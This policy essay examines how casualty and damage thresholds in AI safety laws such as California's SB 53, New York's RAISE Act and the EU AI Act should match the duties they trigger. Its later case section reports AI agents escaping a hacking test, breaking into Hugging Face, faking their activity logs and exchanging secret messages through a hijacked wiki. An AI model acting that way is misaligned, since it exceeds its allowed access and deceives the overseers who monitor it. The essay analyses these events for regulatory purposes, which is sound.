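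Liability deters a company less when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, which counts against reserving liability for the very worst harms. If a company has $100 billion and its model could do $1 trillion of harm, the company will treat that disaster as if it were a tenth as bad. In the formula, r for liability shrinks as s grows beyond what the company owns, so a very high threshold would limit liability to the disasters where it works least well. Safety plans and bans on release have less of this weakness because they don't depend on the company being able to pay for the disaster.

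Insurance could fill some of the gap, but companies that can't pay for the harm they cause have less reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards $70,000 of harm that the person would not have to pay for without insurance. Shavell (2005) considers laws that require a minimum level of assets or insurance to take up a risky activity.

Even a company that wants full cover may not find it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company also says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Lawyers write these passages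 to protect a company from its shareholders, so the passages tend to be pessimistic. Still, probably no insurer is ready to cover a trillion-dollar loss.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks that the right insurance could make AI developers more careful. Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that developers jointly own. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research. Schwarcz and Wolff are more doubtful. They expect insurers to struggle to measure AI risks, as they did with cyberattacks, and to help clients limit their legal exposure without making anything safer. The two sides partly agree, since Trout does not expect useful insurance of this kind to appear by default either.

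Schwartzstein and Shleifer note that governments often regulate large corporations with plenty of money and access to insurance, so inability to pay can't be the whole case for regulation. For a developer with $131 billion, the better argument for rules in advance may be K, or the difficulty of tracing harm, at least until the harm reaches the hundreds of billions.

### When nobody knows the probability

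The weakest input is the probability, p. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated risk assessments can't reliably predict harms that emerge only once people use an AI system in the real world. Published probabilities are often for events other than a particular model causing a billion-dollar incident. Nolan reports, for example, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

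If p is 0.1% instead of 1%, the break-even severity for the report rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, and sensible people could easily disagree about p by a factor of ten. But for liability without K, p cancels out, so a legislator can choose the figure without a forecast, an advantage that disappears once K is large.

It can help to fix the figure and solve for p. A $1 billion figure makes sense for the invented report if at least one covered model in a hundred would otherwise cause an incident of that size, but for the ban only if more than half would. At SB 1047's $500 million, the ban would not be worth its cost even if harm were certain, because it would cost as much as the harm and prevent only 90% of it. The ban in this example is stricter than the one in the bill, which applied only where the risk was "unreasonable". That condition could have prevented many of the unwarranted bans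 that people expect the figure to prevent.

Larger incidents are presumably also rarer. If each tenfold increase in severity makes an incident a tenth as likely, raising the figure leaves expected harm unchanged, and a ban that fails the test at $1 billion will also fail it at $100 billion. A higher figure makes an expensive duty worthwhile only if severity rises faster than probability falls.

### Putting deaths in dollars

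The formula needs s in dollars, but SB 53's threshold also counts deaths and serious injuries. Treating its two figures as equivalent would mean valuing every death and every serious injury at the same amount, about $20 million. Nothing in the statute's definition suggests that the legislators intended this.

If a legislator values a death at $10 million, another invented number, the report breaks even at 100 deaths, liability without K at ten, liability with K at about 2,500, and the ban at about 5,600. At $20 million per death, these figures halve, so the report breaks even at 50. A disagreement about the value of a life could therefore explain the whole difference between SB 53's earlier draft, which used 100 people, and the final law, but it would not change which duty deserves the higher figure.

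The dollar values matter little when the possible harm is extreme. If a model could kill all eight billion people alive, valuing each life at $10 million would make the ban worth its cost even if the chance were one in a hundred million. Someone who takes that possibility seriously will want strong duties under almost any inputs, and will see little reason to debate whether the threshold should be 50 or 100 casualties.

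### Duties that overlap

A law rarely imposes only one duty, and each new duty can prevent only harm that the others don't. Suppose liability already prevents 20% of the harm, and the report would prevent 5% of what remains. The report then prevents 4% of the original harm (r = 4%), and its break-even severity rises from $1 billion to $1.25 billion. If the report would prevent only accidents that liability already prevents, it adds nothing. But one duty may also make another more effective, for instance if a published report gives victims the evidence they need to sue.

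Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using liability and regulation together is often best. The regulator in this analysis can't tell which companies are riskier than average, so it has to set one standard for all of them. If liability makes the riskier companies do more than the standard requires, the regulator can relax the standard for everyone. If companies are too poor to pay damages or too unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing and the standard should not be relaxed.

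The same goes for K. Developers can already be sued for negligence, so only the extra fear a new statute creates should count against it.

### Staying just under the line

A sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, and a stronger one when the duty costs more. A developer would pay up to $0.5 million to avoid the report, and up to its own share of the $500 million loss to avoid the ban.

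A developer can adjust a forecast death toll but not an actual one. If the threshold is 50 deaths and its analysts expect 60 from a plausible attack, they can assume a slightly faster emergency response and get 45. Its lawyers can also argue that the damage would come from two incidents, each below the threshold. Developers have little reason to do this if crossing the threshold only means they have to file a report. If it triggers a ban, managers might press the analysts to revise their assumptions until the forecast falls below 50.

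Thresholds that determine who a law covers are even easier to stay under. A developer could stop a training run just short of SB 53's 10^26 operations. It could not avoid the revenue threshold by splitting into two companies, because the law counts affiliates' revenue too. Even when a statute has no threshold, a company can try to limit its liability by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

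Each of these manoeuvres lowers r, because fewer dangerous models are covered, and adds to the costs, because the company spends money on avoidance. Both effects raise the break-even severity, most of all for duties that were already expensive. A legislator can weaken the incentive to avoid a duty by phasing it in, so that the requirements grow with the risk. Negligence law has always worked roughly like this. Under it, a company that cuts its forecast from 51 casualties to 49 gains almost nothing, because a court would expect nearly the same care in both cases.

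## Setting a figure for safety plans

Adding another danger to a safety plan usually costs a developer little, so under the break-even formula a planning duty can have a fairly low severity threshold. SB 53 keeps the cost down by letting developers choose their own safeguards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". If California cut the figure from 50 people to 30, a developer would have to explain how it handles the risk of an attack that could kill 40, but it might decide that its existing safeguards were enough. If the state dictated the safeguards, each added danger could bring new compulsory measures, and a low figure would be harder to defend. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026),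 supports mandated transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

Large developers also had safety plans before any law required them. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and "many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, since a company that already has a plan loses little from a law that makes its rivals write one. The early plans dealt with much larger disasters. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophe. So large developers can clearly manage some planning, but they may not be able to plan for everything that might kill 51 people.

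The best reason to think they can is that many safeguards work at every scale. Protecting model weights from theft stops thieves who want to kill 60 people as well as those who want to kill 60,000. Filters that block requests for help with weapons work similarly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy on severe risks, states in a footnote that the company's safeguards also cover many harms smaller than the ones the policy is mainly about.

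The overlap is weaker for chemical weapons. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and severely injuring about 50, by the usual count. If a model gave expert help with an attack on that scale, the harm would be above SB 53's figure but below the 100 people in the July draft, and far below thousands. OpenAI prioritizes testing biological capabilities because biological weapons could do more harm, and under the *Preparedness Framework* it uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. A model could be better at chemistry than at biology, so a plan built around pandemics might miss a nerve gas attack, a gap that a figure of 50 could close.

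A low figure can also take attention away from the worst dangers. OpenAI says it set a high bar in the *Preparedness Framework* so that the most severe risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". If a company's six biosecurity experts spend the spring on attacks that could kill 60 people, they have less time for attacks that could kill a million. SB 53 reduces this problem by allowing a framework to have several tiers of thresholds, so a developer can give the smaller attacks a short review and save its most expensive tests for the larger ones.

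### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan for

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its safety framework under SB 53 and as its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The risks it covers include "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages" from a single incident. This matches SB 53's threshold except that it leaves out serious injuries. The omission probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI also states that the document covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

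The *Preparedness Framework* uses much larger numbers. Its April 2025 version counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if those phrases mean only 2,000 people and $200 billion, the newer document's casualty figure is 40 times lower and its damage figure is 200 times lower.

These figures do not decide what OpenAI plans for, since the newer document does not treat weaker models as dangerous. In the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The newer document describes its Tier 2 in almost the same words. Its Tier 3 matches the "Critical" level, which covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could carry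 out the whole engineering process itself. The levels for cyberattacks also match closely. OpenAI still gives priority to biological tests over chemical ones, although a figure of 50 brings many more chemical attacks within the plan.

OpenAI describes its decision about whether a model has reached a tier as a "holistic judgment", and none of the tiers converts a test score into a number of casualties. This isn't necessarily evasion. A laboratory test can show that a model helps a novice make a toxin, but the number of deaths would depend on the attacker, the ventilation and how quickly hospitals diagnosed the poisoning. The same test result could therefore be consistent with an attack that kills 60 people or one that kills 6,000.

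The law's list of dangerous routes seems to have affected the plan more than its figure did. The newer document has a category for loss of control, which includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, a list that comes from SB 53. The *Preparedness Framework* treated several related dangers, such as a model copying itself and resisting shutdown, as topics for further research without fixed thresholds. The newer document also adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is a risk in the EU code but not a route in SB 53.

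Anthropic also emphasised continuity when it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, describing much of the content as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The framework covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon in SB 53, and sabotage by AI systems or loss of control over them. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't mention a casualty figure or any change it made because of one. Both companies have an interest in emphasising continuity, because reporting a change could suggest that they had neglected medium-sized disasters until California law required them to act.

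This evidence only partly supports a low figure. It suggests that planning for 50 casualties cost these two companies little but may also have prevented little harm, so C and r in the break-even formula could both be close to zero. A legislator who wants developers to test for smaller chemical attacks would probably achieve more by requiring a chemical test than by lowering the figure from 50 casualties to 25.

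### How 100 became 50

In July 2025, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. By 5 September, legislators had lowered the figure to 50 and lightened most of the duties. They dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, which the Assembly committee had proposed in July. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

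The documents became simpler too. The July draft required a developer to describe its protocol "in specific detail" and to publish its assessments of the risks from using models inside the company. The September text requires the developer to describe its approach and lets it send confidential summaries of those assessments to the state.

The figure fell from 100 to 50 as the duties shrank, as we would expect if the claim were right. But the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns", and critics who wanted a narrower bill are unlikely to have asked for a lower figure, which makes the law wider. The committee's list of changes doesn't mention the lower figure. Supporters may have won it in return for accepting weaker duties, but that is a guess.

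The lower figure broadened the definition, but most of the other changes narrowed it. In July it covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By September a cyberattack counted only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to help it break into a hospital network, directs every step itself, and causes 120 deaths. The July definition would have covered this, but the September definition probably wouldn't, even though its casualty figure is half as large. The July draft also counted harm from a single "scheme, or course of conduct", while the September text requires a single incident. The lower figure could have been meant to offset these narrower terms just as easily as the lighter duties.

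New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act seems at first to be stronger evidence. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The signed version set the figure at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured. It also prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of harm on that scale, much as SB 1047 would have done. An amendment Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban and lowered the figure to more than 50.

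| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Ban on risky releases | Maximum civil penalty for the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | No | Not yet specified; later $10 million |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | 100 or more | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | More than 50 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
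| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | More than 50 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

The simplest explanation for New York's change is that it copied California. Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that Hochul approved the original act on condition that the legislature bring it more in line with California's. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) finds that the two laws use the same language for safety frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that they share a definition of catastrophic risk. A legislature can adopt another state's definition and duties together without weighing one against the other. The two states are therefore one piece of evidence about how legislators chose 50.

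New York's legislators chose to make some provisions stricter than California's. They gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allowed penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. They also gave a state office the power to write further rules. If they had been matching the threshold to the duties it triggers, these heavier provisions would have been a reason to set a higher threshold.

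States still have a sensible reason to copy another state's figure, because a developer covered by several states can then use one set of risk assessments for all of them. Once California has chosen 50, a higher figure elsewhere would make little difference to that developer's plans, since a plan that covers attacks with 51 victims already covers attacks with 101. A state that chose 25 would add to the developer's work. The lowest figure in any large state therefore tends to become the national figure for planning.

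### Illinois keeps the figure and adds audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its planning duty is almost the same as California's, but a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this the most significant difference between Illinois's law and the other two. Illinois still uses the same severity figure as California, so states do not always raise the threshold when they make the duties heavier.

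This is fairly good evidence that legislators don't adjust the figure to the duty. Whether they should have here depends on what the audit involves. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the duties to plan and publish, lists any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe, and has no power to stop its release.

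The cost of such an audit depends mainly on how many commitments the company has made. Suppose a framework contains 80 commitments, and covering smaller attacks adds another eight. The auditor then has about a tenth more to check. This slightly weakens the case for a low figure, but much less than it would under a ban on release, where a lower figure could keep a whole product off the market.

An audit makes it easier to discover that a developer hasn't followed its safety plan. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the Attorney General within 30 days. A careless company whose failures might go unnoticed in California could have them listed in a signed report in Illinois. The maximum penalty for a first violation is the same in both states, but the expected penalty is probably higher in Illinois because the state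 is more likely to learn of the violation.

Nobody yet knows what the audits will cost, since the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028. From 2029, a state agency must report on the law every year, with any updates it recommends. If the audits prove expensive, the agency could suggest a higher figure, although simplifying the audit would reduce the cost more directly.

### Three quantities of chlorine

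American law on dangerous chemicals has a longer history of attaching different numbers to different duties. Chlorine, a poisonous gas that many waterworks use as a disinfectant, has at least three such numbers. The Environmental Protection Agency lists two in its emergency planning rules (40 CFR part 355) and a third in its accident prevention rules (40 CFR part 68).

| Duty | Quantity of chlorine | What the site must do |
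|---|---|---|
| Release reporting | 10 pounds released within 24 hours | Notify the authorities immediately |
| Emergency planning | 100 pounds on site | Notify state and local planners, name a coordinator and supply information for the community's emergency plan |
| Risk management programme | More than 2,500 pounds in one process | Analyse the worst possible release, run an accident prevention programme and send a risk management plan to the agency |

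A small waterworks with one 150-pound cylinder of chlorine has to help the local planners, but it doesn't need a risk management programme. A standard one-ton container holds 2,000 pounds, so a site with a single container is below the third threshold. If the operator connects a second container to the same process, the full programme applies. The heavier planning duty starts at 25 times the quantity for the lighter one. The ratio is similar for anhydrous ammonia, at 20, with quantities of 500 and 10,000 pounds.

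The chemical rules support the idea that a threshold should depend on the duty it triggers. They give less support to a low figure for AI safety plans, because they contain two kinds of planning. At 100 pounds, a site mostly supplies information, and a local committee writes the emergency plan. At 2,500 pounds, the site must have its own risk management programme. SB 53's planning duty is closer to the second kind, because a large developer must write its own plan, carry it out and comply with it. This suggests a figure nearer the higher end, but the comparison doesn't show how near, because the chemical programme prescribes many of its steps while SB 53 leaves most of them to the company.

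The quantities also differ from SB 53's figure of 50 people because they determine which sites have a duty, as SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue determine which developers do. Once a site has more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine in a process, it must analyse the worst possible release even if only a few people live nearby. A legislator who wanted to copy the chemical system closely would vary the company or model size that triggers each duty, and might leave the casualty figure unchanged.

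The gap may also be partly historical. Congress created the emergency planning duties in 1986 and the risk management programme in 1990, in separate statutes, so nobody designed a single scale. The 1990 law also contains a general duty to identify hazards, keep a facility safe and limit the consequences of accidental releases. Although the system has a precise number for almost everything, this duty has no minimum quantity. It applies even to a single cylinder, much as negligence law applies to a single injury.

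### When a plan becomes evidence

The main objection to a low figure is that a safety plan may expose the developer to penalties and lawsuits. Under SB 53, a developer can owe a penalty for breaking its own framework, and the law preserves existing rights to sue. The Illinois act also preserves those rights. It creates no private right of action, so victims can't sue under the act itself, but they can still sue for negligence, and their lawyers can look for evidence in the documents the act made the company publish.

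California courts have long allowed this kind of evidence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's own safety rules in deciding what reasonable care required. Breaking an internal rule didn't automatically prove negligence, because an organisation may set itself a higher standard than the law does. But a jury may have little sympathy for a company that described a precaution on its website and then didn't take it. The Attorney General's suit over the Hugging Face attack already accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies.

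SB 53 could make a broken promise more damaging than it was in 1968. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a person is presumed negligent if they violate a statute and the violation causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. Since SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, breaking a promise in the framework also violates a statute. The victims' lawyers could therefore argue that the jury should presume negligence unless the company rebuts the presumption.

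The severity threshold might affect whether the presumption applies. A developer sued over three deaths could argue that SB 53 aims to prevent disasters with more than 50 victims, so three deaths are the wrong kind of injury for the presumption. That argument would be weaker if the threshold were ten and stronger if it were 1,000. It's uncertain whether a court would accept either side's argument, but a low threshold for safety plans could in this way increase liability without a change to the liability rules.

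In most suits, though, a higher figure would give the developer little protection. In the earlier hospital example, the developer broke a promise to secure its model's weights. Almost any serious plan would include that promise, whether the law's figure was 50 people or 5,000, so the plaintiffs could quote it in either case. They could also have quoted a voluntary policy, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI had published before SB 53 existed.

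A plan can also help the developer that wrote it. If an accident happens even though the developer followed every step, the plan and the test records are evidence of care. A developer without a plan would have to explain why it thought one unnecessary when all its competitors had one.

If legislators still think the risk of lawsuits is too high, they can limit how plans are used in court without changing the severity threshold. Railroads, for example, must file accident reports with the government, but federal law bars victims from using those reports as evidence in a suit for damages. A similar rule for AI safety plans would let developers write more frankly, but victims would lose evidence of the company's promises to the public, which may be the best evidence they have.

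The objection is strongest when it concerns what companies will write. As an invented example, suppose that covering smaller attacks costs a developer $50,000 in staff time and adds ten specific promises to its framework, each with a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. At up to $1 million per violation, the expected penalties could reach $200,000 a year, four times the staff cost. The developer could avoid nearly all of these penalties by making the promises too vague to break. The penalties would only have moved money from the company to the state, but the public would lose whatever safety the specific promises would have provided.

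Companies already seem to keep their binding promises separate from their more ambitious ones. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model that reaches a Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the safety mitigations section of its SB 53 framework, it commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above "acceptable risk levels". Only the second is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, so breaking the promise in the first would probably not violate the duty to comply with that framework. Anthropic likewise keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document alongside its compliance framework.

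Both companies have another explanation, that their voluntary policies go beyond the law and need to change as the science does. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. But a company would organise its documents in much the same way if its lawyers wanted to prevent courts from enforcing its strongest promises.

SB 53 also lets a developer change its promises, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. That makes a low figure less risky for developers, because they can drop a promise that turns out to be impractical. A plan can therefore get weaker over time, although anyone who compares the versions can see what the company removed.

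California could discourage vague plans by restoring the July draft's requirement for "specific detail". This would probably improve safety more than moving the figure from 50 to 40 or 60. It would also make the planning duty heavier, since developers would have to keep more promises and plaintiffs could cite clearer ones. SB 53's planning duty would then resemble the chemical risk management programme more closely, and legislators would have a better reason to reconsider the figure of 50.

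## Setting a figure for public reports and incident reports

Under SB 53, the public gets a transparency report when a new model comes out. The Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. The office also gets incident reports, which nobody can obtain through a public records request. Most of what developers must disclose about accidents and internal risks therefore reaches only a few officials.

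The 50-person figure affects each kind of report differently. In a transparency report, it limits which risk assessments a large developer has to summarise. SB 53 accepts a system card, the technical document that developers usually release with a new model, so cutting the figure to 25 might add a page or two to a document the company was going to publish anyway. The company can also redact trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

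The duty to send confidential summaries has a different weakness. It covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that does no assessments has nothing to send. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the think tank LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that a duty of this kind encourages companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously unless the law sets minimum requirements. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a large developer to follow its own framework, which must describe how it assesses these risks. A lower figure would bring more assessments under the duty, but it wouldn't make a reluctant company carry them out.

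With incident reports, the figure can decide whether the state hears about an event at all.

### Reports as evidence for later rules

The main argument for a low figure is that nobody yet knows which AI failures are early signs of a disaster, and reports can help a government find out. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce information for writing better rules later. One of their main principles is adverse event reporting, or collecting reports of harm from products already in use. They argue that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious accident, and that existing agencies may be able to deal with some of the problems that reports uncover.

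They also want the thresholds for disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting to follow from what each policy is meant to achieve. This is close to the first part of the claim, that nobody can judge a figure without knowing the duty it triggers. But their examples are computing power and numbers of users, which determine who a law covers, so applying the principle to a casualty figure goes further than they did. They took no position on any particular bill.

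*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, applies similar reasoning to SB 53. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The report treats SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma by gathering evidence first, and concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report isn't independent support for the earlier one, since Scott Singer was a lead writer of both.

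A rough calculation with invented inputs shows why the evidence could be worth its cost. Suppose an incident report costs a developer $20,000 in staff and legal time, and all developers together send 200 a year, for a total of $4 million. If the reports give officials and other developers a 1% chance of preventing a $1 billion accident, the expected benefit is $10 million. The reports would break even at a 0.4% chance. The benefit depends on someone reading the reports and acting on them.

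Incident reports are useful because they help prevent the next accident, so the harm in the one being reported is a poor guide to a report's value. Officials may learn more from a model that escapes a test and hurts nobody than from a fatal accident with a familiar cause. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard. They would keep the narrower categories in today's laws for more onerous disclosures. American chemical rules already require companies to report a ten-pound chlorine leak even if nobody breathes it in.

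### Which incidents count in California

SB 53 requires very little in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. We would expect a duty this light to have a low severity threshold throughout.

SB 53 sets a severity figure for only some incidents. A loss of control or a breach of a model's weights counts if it results in any death or injury, while other harm, and deception by a model, count only if they involve a catastrophic risk.

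The combination leaves a gap for misuse. Suppose a customer uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and kills 40 people. Nobody has stolen the weights, the model hasn't escaped anyone's control, and it hasn't deceived its developer. The only category left is harm from a catastrophic risk. If that requires more than 50 casualties, the developer has no duty to report the attack, although it would have to report a loss of control that broke someone's arm.

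A court might read the category more broadly. The definition refers to a risk of harm to more than 50 people, so if the attack could easily have killed 500, the state could argue that the risk materialised even though only 40 died. Arnold and Llerena take the stricter view that the harm itself must exceed the figure. The statute doesn't settle the question, so a company deciding whether to report within 15 days would have to guess.

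If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights, SB 53 also does not require the developer to report the theft until it leads to a death or injury. An early report would be most useful here, because officials might still be able to warn likely targets. A California Legislature analysis of the bill's amendments shows that legislators deliberately narrowed some incident categories to events that "actually result in harm".

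Lowering the figure from 50 to one would close the first gap but not the second. The legislature would have to remove the injury requirement to cover stolen weights.

### How the EU sorts incidents

The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent of the 50-person figure. Its definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes "the death of a person". The definition also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

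The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the Act, turns that phrase into specific deadlines. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the relevant part, gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

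| Event | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| A model causes one death after a loss of control | 15 days | 10 days |
| A model's medical advice leads to one death | No report | 10 days |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | No report | 5 days |
| A model hacks another company and nobody gets hurt | Only if it deceived its developer in a way that shows higher catastrophic risk | 5 days, if the breach is serious |
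| A model's attack causes a serious, irreversible power failure with no injuries and $200 million in damage | Same as for the hack | 2 days |

SB 53's 24-hour deadline applies instead if a reportable incident poses an imminent danger.

Under the EU deadlines, a company has five days to report a cyberattack but ten to report a death, so the deadlines don't get shorter as the harm gets worse. One likely reason is that the authorities can still limit the damage from an intrusion or a stolen model. A single casualty figure can't measure both how severe an incident is and how urgently the authorities need to know about it.

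The code requires much more work than SB 53 does. After the first report, the company must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The level of detail required depends on how severe the incident was, which makes a low threshold easier to defend.

Near misses, which the code defines as serious incidents that could have happened but didn't, have no reporting deadline of their own. Companies have to include relevant patterns of near misses only when they report a serious incident.

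### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face break-in

Agents built on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No one was physically injured, and the known financial harm was limited. These facts rule out three of SB 53's four categories, leaving only the one for deception.

The state would first have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't clear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. But in late August, an investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

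The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is narrower than the one described in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and there is no sign that it designed the test to make them deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

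The hardest element to prove is a materially increased catastrophic risk. The severity threshold matters here even though nobody was hurt, because the state would have to connect a break-in with limited damage to a future incident with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena think the connection is weak, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities could raise that risk. But a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the three routes in SB 53's definition, and the agents had just carried one out. The state's argument would be much easier if the threshold were $10 million.

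California's emergency office concluded that the break-in was below the threshold. That reading of the statute is reasonable, but the METR findings make the opposite reading stronger than it looked in July.

The EU code lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a company must report within five days. But the code can't extend the Act, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The break-in would have to count as one of the harms the definition does list, such as serious harm to property, and it's unclear whether access to confidential data is enough. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems but not the duty for general-purpose models.

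It is also unclear whether companies must report incidents involving unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the reporting duty applies once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI blamed the break-in mainly on a research model it had never released. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which could matter if it was already on the EU market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in was reportable but future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches these cases.

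### What OpenAI disclosed

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later, and a spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. So the public learned of the break-in quickly, although neither law forced the disclosure.

But OpenAI could choose what outsiders examined. It limited METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A government with investigative powers could have asked about both.

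Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into the matter. The AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story.

Formal reporting has been uneven in two other incidents. OpenAI filed an EU report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages, but the Commission wouldn't disclose when the report arrived. OpenAI had sent no formal report about a separate security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv also says the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

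OpenAI has since asked California to tighten SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the company's proposed definition of a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The proposal would require developers to monitor for such conduct while a model is still in training or testing. The definition contains no casualty or damage figure. It would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but not a model that escaped its test environment and hid on OpenAI's own network.

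In November, the state's Government Operations Agency also recommended more incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The press release cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If SB 53's reporting duty misses most of these, officials have to rely on companies to volunteer much of the evidence the duty was meant to produce.

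### Employees who report dangers

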